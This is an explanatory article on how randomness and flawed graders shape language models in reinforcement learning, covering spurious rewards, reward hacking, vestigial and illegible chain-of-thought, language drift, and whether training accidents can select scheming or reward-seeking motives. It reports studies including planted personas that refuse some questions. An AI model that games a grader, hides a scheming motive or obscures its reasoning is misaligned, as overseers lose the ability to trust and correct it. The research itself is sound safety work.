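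Chance still had a large effect. In a separate experiment with the later version, random coin-flip rewards produced an average gain of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged below 20%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. A positive average doesn't prove that the updates consistently pushed the model toward better answers, because a model that starts at 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall, and undirected changes could therefore raise the average.

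The best current explanation is that random rewards change how often a model uses behaviours it already has, and its score rises if it uses a better one more often. For Qwen2.5-Math, those behaviours included writing code, following the expected format and probably recalling solutions. Memorisation and low baselines inflated the original result, but random rewards can raise a score without either. Clipping can favour common behaviours, as the derivation and the two-option task show. How much clipping contributes in large models is unsettled, because similar experiments have produced gains, losses and no change.

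These results also partly answer the question of whether accidents or starting tendencies determine a machine's habits. The Qwen runs with clipping mostly moved towards the same style, as the pigeons moved towards their built-in behaviours. But the OLMo runs started from identical weights and ended far apart.

### Graders that make mistakes

Most training uses a grader that is right more often than a coin flip but still makes errors. Suppose it rewards a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, and that a fraction p of the model's answers are right. The average reward is then f + (t − f)p. Subtracting this baseline gives the average advantages:

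$$\begin{aligned}A_{\text{right}} &= t-\big[f+(t-f)p\big]=(t-f)(1-p)\\ A_{\text{wrong}} &= f-\big[f+(t-f)p\big]=-(t-f)\,p\end{aligned}$$

With a perfect grader, the advantages would be 1 − p and −p. If the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they multiply both advantages by t − f. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, uses the same model and identifies t − f as Youden's index, a standard measure of a test's quality.

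Suppose the grader rewards 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 40% of the time. The gap between those reward rates is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so right answers get an average advantage of +0.3 instead of +0.6, and wrong ones get −0.2 instead of −0.4. The rewards vary about as much as they would with a perfect grader, so the signal is half as strong relative to the noise. The model therefore needs roughly four times as many answers for equally reliable updates.

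| Grader | Rewards right answers | Rewards wrong answers | Gap | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | Learns at full strength |
| Noisy | 80% | 30% | 0.5 | Learns at half strength |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | No signal |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | No update |
| Inverted | 0% | 100% | −1 | Learns wrong answers |

The gap is a better guide to whether a model can learn from a grader than the overall error rate. If only 5% of answers are right, a grader that rejects everything is correct 95% of the time, but the model can't learn anything from it. The noisy grader in the table would be wrong about 30% of the time, yet the model could still learn from it.

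Rad and colleagues simulated such a grader by adding errors at chosen rates while training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) summarises their finding that wrong answers die out when the gap is positive and spread when it is negative.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this prediction in three model families, using errors that occur naturally in weak software tests. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests declined in one family, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two, even when training lasted twice as long. So a positive gap kept these errors from spreading but did not remove them during these runs.

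The average also hid differences between tasks. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated in particular tasks. A model learns each task from the gap on that task. If grading were perfect on three quarters of the tasks and inverted on the rest, the average gap would still be 0.5, but the model would learn wrong answers to a quarter of the tasks.

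Experiments with Qwen models need particular care, because a model that improves with a noisy grader might also have improved with coin-flip rewards. On MATH-500, correct rewards beat coin-flip rewards by only 7.7 points, and majority voting, an imperfect grader, beat them by 5.7. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends including spurious rewards as a control. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gives a cleaner comparison because, on the AIME problems, it improved with correct rewards and majority voting but not with the spurious rewards.

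### Errors that favour a feature

The formula assumes that the grader treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that it rewards 50% of wrong answers that end with a summary and 10% of those that don't. If half of all answers end with a summary, the grader still rewards 30% of wrong answers overall, and the gap is still 0.5.

When 40% of answers are right, the average reward is 0.5. Right answers have an advantage of +0.3 with or without a summary. Wrong answers have an advantage of 0 with a summary and −0.4 without one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the advantage is +0.12 with a summary and −0.12 without. The model therefore learns to write summaries at the same time as it learns to solve problems. This is reward hacking, because the summaries raise the average reward without making any answer more accurate.

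When Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps. Assigning rewards by coin flip also made the model write code more often, but much more gradually.

A favoured feature may also explain why the wrong-label reward helped, even though it never rewarded a right answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, so the reward reinforced largely correct reasoning. To earn the reward, the model also had to give an answer that the grader could read. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the inverted reward was higher for answers further from the truth, and performance collapsed.

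## Unneeded and unreadable text in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. When developers train it on problems with checkable answers, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so useless sentences share the credit for a right answer. An unreadable sentence also receives the same reward as a clear one if the same answer follows.

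Reasoning models are therefore a natural place to look for spurious credit. They are also convenient to study because researchers can delete or rewrite a passage of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### The loan experiment

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) argued that much of this text is left over from training. Vestigial reasoning is text that was correlated with reward during training but the model does not need for its answer. The name comes from vestigial organs, which remain in a species after losing their function.

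The main example is *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded decisions that matched a simple hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to apply the rule but often wrote about other things instead of mentioning it.

In Biddulph's account, the model at first approves some Canadian applicants by chance, perhaps after writing a paragraph about their savings. The reward strengthens both the approval and the paragraph. Over many applications, the model learns to connect nationality with approval, either by writing the nationality down and reasoning from it or by using it directly while reading the application. Once the model can use nationality directly, writing it down no longer raises the reward, and neither does leaving out the paragraph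 about savings, so the reasoning stays roughly as it was when the model mastered the task.

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would mostly make the same decisions without its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing each response to begin with the recommendation:

| Condition | Decisions that followed the hidden rule |
| --- | --- |
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, though the prompt still asked for an analysis | 73.6% |
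| No reasoning, and the prompt asked only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concluded that the network could usually do the work by itself, and thought the drop came from the unfamiliar format. Of the two prompts, the one that no longer asked for an analysis recovered 7.7 points, which supports part of that explanation.

But the text may still have helped the model decide. If the rule called for approving half of the applications, guessing would score 50%, and the model without reasoning kept only about 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph mentions in a footnote that the model might write some indicator when the applicant is Canadian and use it when deciding. For example, it might call a Canadian's finances "steady" and an American's "precarious". The model would then depend on that sentence even though its literal content was irrelevant.

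A reader of *Do models say what they learn?* suggested a way to train a model out of this dependence. The model starts responding to two applications that differ only in the decisive word, and the trainer swaps the half-written reasoning between the two responses. To earn the reward, the model has to ignore reasoning that conflicts with the application. The same swap could also test for the dependence without any training, since a decision that followed the swapped text instead of the application would show that the text had influenced it.

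Arditi and colleagues also varied the hidden rule. They found that after training, the model tended to mention a fact more often if mentioning it had been positively correlated with correct decisions before training, and less often if the correlation had been negative.

Suppose the rule is to approve only loan applicants whose net income is negative. The untrained model mentions income in 60% of its responses and decides correctly in 20% of those, because it usually rejects people who are losing money. In the other responses it decides correctly half the time. The average reward is 0.32, so responses that mention income have an average advantage of −0.12 and the others have +0.18. Training therefore makes the model write less about income and more about other details, such as the applicant's master's degree. If the model later learns to use income without writing about it, every response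 earns the reward, and training no longer reduces mentions of income.

The loan reasoning thus spread mostly through correlation with success, as hitchhiking traits do, and less through luck.

### Whether training removes useless text

Biddulph points out that the loan task is simple enough to do without reasoning, so if training removed everything a model didn't need, the loan model would eventually write no reasoning at all, which nobody seems to expect.

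A commenter on the post replied that useless tokens would mostly disappear if developers penalised length, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on inputs like those it trained on. The commenter noted that models such as DeepSeek's R1 had no length penalty, so they learned to reason at excessive length. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, but advised against using one because it would also push the model to fit its useful reasoning into fewer tokens, which could make that reasoning harder to read. Biddulph also suggested that unneeded text may be worth keeping because, like a fossil, it preserves clues, though unreliable ones, to what the model used to consider.

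How quickly a length penalty works depends on its size. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, describes a penalty used in mathematics and coding tasks. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Above a soft limit, initially about 8,000 tokens, the reward for a correct answer fell linearly with length, reaching −1 at about 64,000 tokens.

Each token above the soft limit therefore lowered the reward by about 0.000036. A useless passage of 100 tokens lowered it by 0.0036 if the answer was correct and by nothing if it was wrong, or by about 0.0018 on average for a model that was right half the time. By the rule for small penalties derived earlier, this penalty would take about 1.25 million attempts to match the effect of random drift. The penalty for a useless passage of 1,000 tokens would take only about 12,500. A length penalty should therefore remove long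 detours much sooner than odd phrases.

This penalty also had no effect on answers below the soft limit, and Meta raised that limit steadily until the penalty disappeared after 10,000 training steps. From then on, useless text again lowered the reward only if it made the model run out of space.

Some training methods favour longer text. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a per-token penalty of 0.00058 if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, the model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing more. *CWM* avoids this bias by dividing by the same fixed number for every answer. Rambling reasoning from a model trained with the original formula may have come from this consistent bias rather than from accidental credit.

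### Gibberish in successful attempts

*CWM* also gives one of the most direct reports of reinforcement increasing useless-looking text. Gibberish became rarer at the start of training because it usually lowers the reward, but it could increase again when some attempts that contained it succeeded and the update reinforced them. This happened especially in software-engineering tasks, where one attempt could last 128 turns and 131,000 tokens. In an attempt that long, the model can write a garbled passage in one turn and still fix the bug in a later one.

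Group-based credit amplifies such accidents on hard problems. If one attempt in eight succeeds, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If gibberish happens to appear in the success and in six of the failures, its net credit is still positive. Over many attempts, gibberish that lowers the chance of success gets negative credit on average. But that credit comes as many small losses and a few large gains, so an early gain can make gibberish common before the losses offset it.

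Meta solved this by discarding any attempt that contained a rare token to which the model had given a probability below about one in 950,000, roughly a seventh of the probability it would have if tokens were picked at random. This stopped the increase. Accidental credit is the most likely explanation, but it has not been established, because *CWM* does not report whether the gibberish contributed to the successful attempts.

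### Illegible reasoning and the effect of faulty software

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the broadest survey of unreadable reasoning, covering 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote a clear final answer. Claude models were more legible. Within a family of similarly trained models, larger ones tended to be less legible. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

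Jose tested R1 three times on each of 100 graduate-level science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its attempts scored above 7.

Jose also cut models' reasoning off at a legibility threshold and made them answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts contributed to the answers. But the cut also removes everything after it, including any readable steps. A fairer comparison would cut equally long but readable reasoning at the same point. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss would come from stopping early rather than from losing the illegible text.

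A larger problem emerged when nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 test. R1's weights are public, and several companies run the model for customers. The new test used the same code and the same questions but a different company:

| R1's results | Company in the original test | Company in the new test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
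| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No attempt in the new test scored above 5. The original company's version also did worst where it was least legible. On questions with an average illegibility score of at least 7, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the other company's version.

Much of R1's gibberish therefore seems to have come from how one company ran the model, so training may have had little to do with it. Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper did not support some of its claims. GPT-4o had also given high scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

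Jose still thought illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help more. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness had little overall correlation.

Faulty software is unlikely to explain the unreadable text in OpenAI's models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that Apollo Research and the evaluation group METR both found phrases like "parted disclaim marinade" in these models' reasoning, followed by clear answers. The post describes difficulty reproducing this with open models. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often when reasoning about science puzzles as people do in ordinary text.

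### Language drift

Unreadable text could also appear gradually, as a model's wording moves away from ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define this language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, π is the model, and P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The KL divergence is large when the model gives very low probability to something a person might well write.

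Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only correct answers in reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift, because the model can change its reasoning in any way that doesn't affect its answers. They also prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below some finite limit, because a model that imitates a fixed set of texts ever more closely can't move arbitrarily far from them. Finally, they prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn.

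The third result follows from the definition. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must give the best answer every time, which leaves zero probability for every other answer. People sometimes give those other answers, so the model's divergence from human text is infinite. Any model with finite divergence can therefore earn more reward by moving slightly towards always giving the best answer.

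But this kind of drift need not make text harder to read. Suppose 70% of people write one clear, correct solution to a problem, and the other 30% write a clear but wrong one. A model that writes the correct solution 90% of the time, and the wrong one otherwise, has a drift of 0.15. The drift is 0.78 at 99% and 1.46 at 99.9%. It grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, even though the model still writes ordinary English.

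Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come from the answers alone. They reply that human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers on problems too hard for people, so a model that kept the same reasoning but gave right answers would have changed what the reasoning means. But the model could instead use plain language to write a correct argument that people rarely think of. The theorem would count this as drift too, so it does not show that making models write readable reasoning must reduce their performance.

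The result about unlimited drift likewise shows only that such drift is possible. Sullivan and Koller say that rewarding correct answers permits drift but doesn't cause it by itself. They expect drift when a task forces a model to find new behaviour, but not when the model only has to use existing behaviour more often.

To test this, they took three small models that had completed only general pre-training and trained them on school-level word problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, with five runs of each. Three small chat models then read part of each trained model's reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed its answer. In the table, a negative legibility figure means that text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from fine-tuning.

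| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to the chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The untrained models often answered a question and then invented more questions, so the first row counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved after training, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and only their reasoning became harder to follow. The pattern remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

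This fits their hypothesis, but three models and one set of problems are too few to separate the effect of the task's novelty from other differences between the models. The fine-tuned models also learned from worked solutions in one consistent style. That style may have been familiar to the chat models, which would make text from reinforcement learning look worse by comparison.

The drift was mild. One Llama model called the $100 price of grooming a dog the "total cost of the dog", then correctly worked out the discounted price. A Gemma model wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row before solving the problem. Neither example resembled the strings of unrelated words in OpenAI's models.

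Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used their reasoning. When they replaced it with reasoning of similar length about a different problem, the model's original answer became much less likely. In one Llama run, its probability fell by 0.69 on average. The answers therefore depended on the reasoning as a whole, despite the drift. This test can't show whether each sentence mattered, and the repeated line about sausages may well have contributed nothing.

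### Four explanations and their predictions

Odd text could have spread through chance reinforcement. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and then wears them to every important game.

The neutral drift described in earlier sections can also affect a model's choice of words. The model does reason in the text, but its words have moved away from their usual meanings because nothing in the reward keeps those meanings fixed. The new wording is no better than ordinary language.

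If the text is useful shorthand, it helps the model earn reward, for example by fitting more reasoning into fewer tokens. 1a3orn also suggests that nonsense could be useful without expressing any thought, by moving the model away from a line of reasoning it is stuck in.

Finally, the odd text may be a habit learned from earlier training data. People write messy notes while solving problems, and a model trained on such notes may write the same way.

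| Explanation | If researchers delete the text | If they rewrite it in plain language | If they penalise it during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance reinforcement | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | It disappears at no lasting cost |
| Drift without cost | Large loss | Little loss | Ordinary wording returns at no lasting cost |
| Useful shorthand | Large loss | Longer text or lower accuracy | Lasting loss of accuracy, or longer answers |
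| Habits from earlier data | Same loss as for ordinary text with that content | Little loss | Another familiar style replaces it at no lasting cost |

Another check is to replace the text with irrelevant text of the same length. A model can do some computation while it produces each token, whatever the token is, so even meaningless text may help it work out an answer. If the model needs only this extra computation, deleting the text will lower its accuracy but replacing it with irrelevant text will not.

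The predictions in the table are similar for drift and earlier habits, but repeated runs from the same starting model can distinguish the two, because only drift should take the runs in different directions. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, models from the Llama and Gemma runs were worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. However, the fine-tuned models all learned the same style, so their reasoning would be easier for one another to follow whether or not the reinforcement learning runs drifted apart.

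### Problems with removing text

Removing text from a trained model's reasoning can lower its accuracy even if the text was useless, because the model has never had to answer without it. An athlete who always wears red socks might also play worse on the first day without them. Researchers could reduce this problem by briefly training the model without the text. If its accuracy recovers quickly, the model didn't need the text.

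Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn three of these interventions into scores. They remove the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated task. The score for removal is

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\ln p-\ln p'}{-(\ln p+\ln p')}$$

where p is the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning and p′ is the probability of the same answer with no reasoning. A score of 0 means that removal made no difference, and a score near 1 means that the answer became much less likely.

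To check the scores, the researchers trained models to have known faults. One model learned to write calendar calculations before answering puzzles about strings of 0s and 1s, so the content of its reasoning could not have helped. The scores distinguished this model from others with different faults. But the models learned these faults by imitating specially prepared text, so the experiment does not show how often reinforcement learning produces them.

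A model can also get a high necessity score when it would usually give the same answer without its reasoning. In the loan figures, the model gives its answer a probability of 99.5% with reasoning and 73.6% without, and the score is 0.97, close to the maximum. The score is high because the formula compares logarithms, which are close to zero for a nearly certain answer. This is less of a problem for Liu and colleagues because they compare each model with a healthy version instead of relying on the score alone.

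### Evidence for each explanation

A close study of DeepSeek V3.2 favours habits learned from earlier data as the explanation for its unreadable text. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines the model's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the reasoning gets longer, the model drops verbs and spaces, abbreviates names and occasionally switches to Chinese. These changes look like useful shorthand because DeepSeek had penalised length in training.

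However, the shorthand often saves no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, but the abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, while the same passage with the full words took 89. An efficient code that a model had developed itself would not be longer than English, so the model may instead be imitating people's handwritten notes, where abbreviations do save effort.

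Some of the Chinese words also contain typing errors. In one example, the model wrote a character that makes no sense in context but sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by pronunciation. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from human text.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes another effect of earlier data. After GRPO training on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean or Ukrainian, models tended to go back to reasoning in the language that dominated their pre-training. This habit may also be useful, since a model might reason better in that language.

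Experiments that penalize unreadable text give some support to the idea that it is useful shorthand. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller note that a reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but reduced performance. The reduction was slight, but 1a3orn argues that harmless drift can't be the whole explanation, because correcting it should not have reduced performance at all. A small loss could also come from giving the model a second goal during limited training, so the evidence would be stronger if the loss persisted after much longer training.

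The cause of the strange words in o3's reasoning is still disputed. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who had studied the transcripts reported that long repetitions of words such as "disclaim" seemed to come mostly from later safety training. Before that stage, o3 used some words with new meanings but repeated itself much less. If so, lucky rewards during the earlier reinforcement learning did not cause most of the repetition, though drift or useful shorthand could still explain the new meanings.

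Other participants replied that models from several other companies, some more capable than o3, reason in much more ordinary language. This counts against the idea that strong reasoning requires a private shorthand. It is weaker evidence about drift, because those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, or started from models whose reasoning was already clear. A new model can also inherit odd words by training on an older model's reasoning, much as OpenAI's later models inherited goblins, so words that appear in several generations may have arisen only once. Outsiders can't run the deletion and rewriting tests on o3 because OpenAI has not released its weights.

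## Whether accidents of training shape lasting motives

A useless pawn push or a strange word is visible in a system's behavior, whereas a motive is an internal pattern that influences choices in many situations, such as aiming to help the user or aiming for a high score. The word "motive" here implies nothing about feelings. A coding model could write working programs for either reason. If the tests are thorough, both motives lead to the same programs and the same reward, so a policy gradient favors neither, as with two equally good chess moves. The motives can lead to different behavior when tests are weak or missing, because a model that aims for the score may skip whatever the tests don't check. Chance could therefore decide which motive a model ends up with, and its training scores would not reveal which one it has.

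### A toy model of hidden motives

Geodesic extended its simulated policy so that each attempt first draws one of three patterns of thought, which determines its chance of success. Ineffective cognition usually fails, and aligned cognition usually succeeds. Misaligned cognition does as well as aligned cognition on the training tasks but usually fails elsewhere.

If w is the probability of each pattern c, and r(a) is the reward for action a, the expected reward is

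$$J=\sum_c w_c\sum_a P(a\mid c)\,r(a)=\sum_c w_c\,\bar r_c$$

where r̄ is the average reward that a pattern earns. This is the same formula as for a policy that chooses directly among actions. The aligned and misaligned patterns are two equally good moves, and the ineffective pattern is the blunder. By the rich-get-richer proof, whichever good pattern starts out more common keeps gaining on the other while training eliminates the ineffective one.

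Suppose that ineffective cognition succeeds at 10% of tasks everywhere and aligned cognition at 90%. Misaligned cognition succeeds at 90% in training and 10% elsewhere. The model starts with 80% ineffective cognition, and training continues with exact average updates until only 1% is left:

| Aligned / misaligned at the start | Aligned / misaligned after training | Success in training | Success elsewhere |
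| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% / 8% | 89% / 10% | 89% | 81% |
| 10% / 10% | 49.5% / 49.5% | 89% | 50% |
| 8% / 12% | 10% / 89% | 89% | 18% |

The training scores are the same in all three cases. In Geodesic's own simulation, three runs that started with different mixtures of aligned and misaligned cognition also looked the same in training, but only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned cognition did well elsewhere. The tie in the middle row would not last in practice, because updates are computed from samples. Chance would give one pattern a lead, and the feedback would enlarge it.

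The model assumes that the two motives earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that they might not, because a scheming motive could be exposed during training. This makes it slightly less likely to produce the rewarded action, so an honest motive could gain on it even from far behind. Suppose the scheming motive earns 1% less reward. By the earlier rule for small penalties, the effect of this difference matches that of the noise after about 40,000 attempts when the two motives are about equally likely. It would take far longer to work against a scheming motive that was already dominant. If the grader is easy to fool, the honest motive may earn less reward instead.

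### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built hidden alternatives of this kind into language models. They wrote sample answers to multiple-choice science questions for two characters, Alice and Bob. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the opposite. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 of these samples, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

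The researchers then used GRPO on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model adopted the Alice persona almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, though the two sets differed only in their labels. The original model had scored about 65% before any training, so the final model could evidently still answer the questions but refused those labelled B. When the researchers trained on B questions instead, Bob became the dominant persona and accuracy on A questions fell to zero.

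The result held for larger models and for other model families. These are averages over five runs:

| Model | Accuracy on A (trained) | Accuracy on B (not trained) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |

The effect also appeared in a version without names, where the model answered A questions when it reasoned in English and B questions when it reasoned in Chinese. Training on B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on those questions fell from 55% to 11%. The reward depended only on the final answer, so Chinese spread because it accompanied correct answers.

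In a version with twenty characters, each answered questions marked with any of three labels, out of six, and refused the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

These experiments show that training can select a hidden pattern that behaves badly elsewhere, but they are not evidence that the selection depends on chance. Bob refuses every A question, so he earns no reward in training on A, and the reward clearly separates the two characters. Accuracy on B questions fell to zero in all the runs summarised in the table. When the reward favours one pattern this strongly, the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) makes little difference.

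A version with years comes closer to Geodesic's tie. Three characters supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the samples. They answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions rewards the second and third characters equally. The second, which had three times as many samples as the third, rose to 81%, so the starting mixture correctly predicted which would win. Training then on 2026 questions, which only the third character answered, ended that lead and raised the third character to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, since none of the characters answered them.

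Barzdukas and colleagues planted these characters deliberately and gave them obvious cues. They call their setup simple and artificial, and had trouble making it more natural in several ways at once. The experiments therefore don't show how often ordinary training produces such mixtures.

### One run and many copies

The argument that accidents matter is that chance can decide whether training reinforces a rare motive. Suppose a motive appears in one attempt out of 10,000. It then has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 100 updates of 64 attempts each. If it doesn't appear, training cannot reinforce it directly, so two runs from the same starting model could diverge in their first hours. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to model differences between individual animals, describes the same mechanism, in which early perturbations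 can push an agent into behaviour with lasting individual biases.

Developers also train very few large models from start to finish. If one run in ten would produce a bad motive, a developer that trains a single flagship model has a one-in-ten chance of getting that motive. Every copy of the model then has the same motive, whereas Skinner's pigeons developed several different rituals.

Ordinary rewards depend on what a model does, not on why it does it. More training on the same tasks makes a model better at them, but it doesn't separate two motives that always lead to the same actions on those tasks. To separate them, developers need tasks where the motives lead to different actions, and a grader that scores those actions correctly.

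### Large batches and the starting model

Large batches greatly reduce the role of chance. In Geodesic's toy model with a step size of 0.1, 400 updates and 1,000 attempts per update, chance decides which of the two good motives wins only when they start almost exactly level. Sampling noise typically moves the log-odds between them by no more than about 0.06 in total, before feedback enlarges it. If the model begins with 10.5% aligned and 9.5% misaligned cognition, the aligned motive starts with a log-odds lead of 0.1. Feedback enlarges this initial lead at least as much as it enlarges later noise, so the aligned motive should win in roughly 94% of runs or more.

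With large batches, chance also has less effect on which rare motives appear during training. A motive that occurs in one of every 10,000 attempts is almost certain to appear somewhere in 100 updates of 1,000 attempts each, so different runs will have had the opportunity to reinforce the same motives.

The starting model then matters most, and language models start with strong tendencies. Anthropic explains that they first learn to predict text from books, articles and conversations, which requires them to learn rich patterns of thought. On one view, called the persona selection model, later training mostly selects among characters the model has already learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning would then select from a limited set of coherent characters, and small accidents would rarely produce a new one. The result would be more predictable but not necessarily safe, because the starting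 tendencies may be bad.

Over a long training run, steady correlations also outweigh chance. A motive that is even slightly more common in successful attempts than in failed ones should therefore tend to spread, as the features that Soubki and colleagues tracked generally did.

### Seeking reward or learning each task

The behavioral selection model describes several kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward. An AI might seek reward for its own sake. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and earn reward only to keep its influence, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have several narrow motives, each suited to a particular kind of task. If all of these earn the same reward, which one the AI acquires depends instead on how common each was at the start and how easily training reaches it.

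*Physics of RL* makes the contest between reward-seeking and a patchwork precise. For each environment, the average reward is

$$R = p\,S + (1-p)\,L$$

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about how to get reward. S is its average reward in those attempts, and L is its average reward in the rest, where it relies on skills specific to that environment. All three change during training, and each kind of skill improves faster the more the model uses it.

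In a single environment, reward-seeking has to become common before local skill earns as much reward, because after that the reward no longer favours further reward-seeking. Reward-seeking starts out rare, so local skill is practised far more. Reward-seeking can still win out if it begins with a large enough advantage and local skill improves slowly, or if it has no initial advantage but improves so quickly that it soon earns more.

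When learning transfers between environments, adding more of them changes how reward-seeking competes with local skills. Suppose that reward-seeking learned in one environment transfers at 50% to every other. With 100 environments trained in parallel, it is strengthened 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times as much as it would be in one. Local skills that transfer at only 1% are strengthened about twice as much. *Physics of RL* found in simulations that reward-seeking became more common with more varied training, even when environments varied in starting skills and in similarity to one another. The result required reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as local skills.

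Those conditions may not hold. The toy model assumes that practice on attempts without reward-seeking never improves attempts with it. Relaxing this assumption would favor reward-seeking, because local skill would raise S as well. But a reader of the post pointed out that reasoning about reward has a downside. If a model needs the local skill anyway, it might do better to improve that skill than to think about the grader. The post proposes testing the theory on small language models in which researchers set the starting rate of reward-seeking and the size of its advantage, but it reports no such experiment.

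In varied training, accidents should also affect narrow habits much more than broad motives. Suppose a run has a million attempts spread evenly over 1,000 environments. A general motive that raises the average reward by 0.01 benefits from all million attempts, and near even odds its expected gain is about five times the noise. A local habit with the same benefit in just one environment gets 1,000 attempts, so its expected gain is only about a sixth of the noise, and it ends up less common than it began in about 44% of runs. Two broad motives would still drift if they earned exactly equal rewards.

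### Repeated runs and planted traits

One can measure the effect of accidents by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) came close to this with 60 runs of Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. Every run used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 with no stated criteria. In half of the runs, the model was asked for this reward as a simple grade. In the other half, it was told that it could use the training to shape itself.

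All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed human-like feelings, one spoke as a party loyalist and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The names they gave themselves ranged from Llama 3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Most versions were fairly consistent across questions, so the differences were not just noise in individual answers. But some of the claims about feelings mean little, because many versions tended to answer "Yes" to any question.

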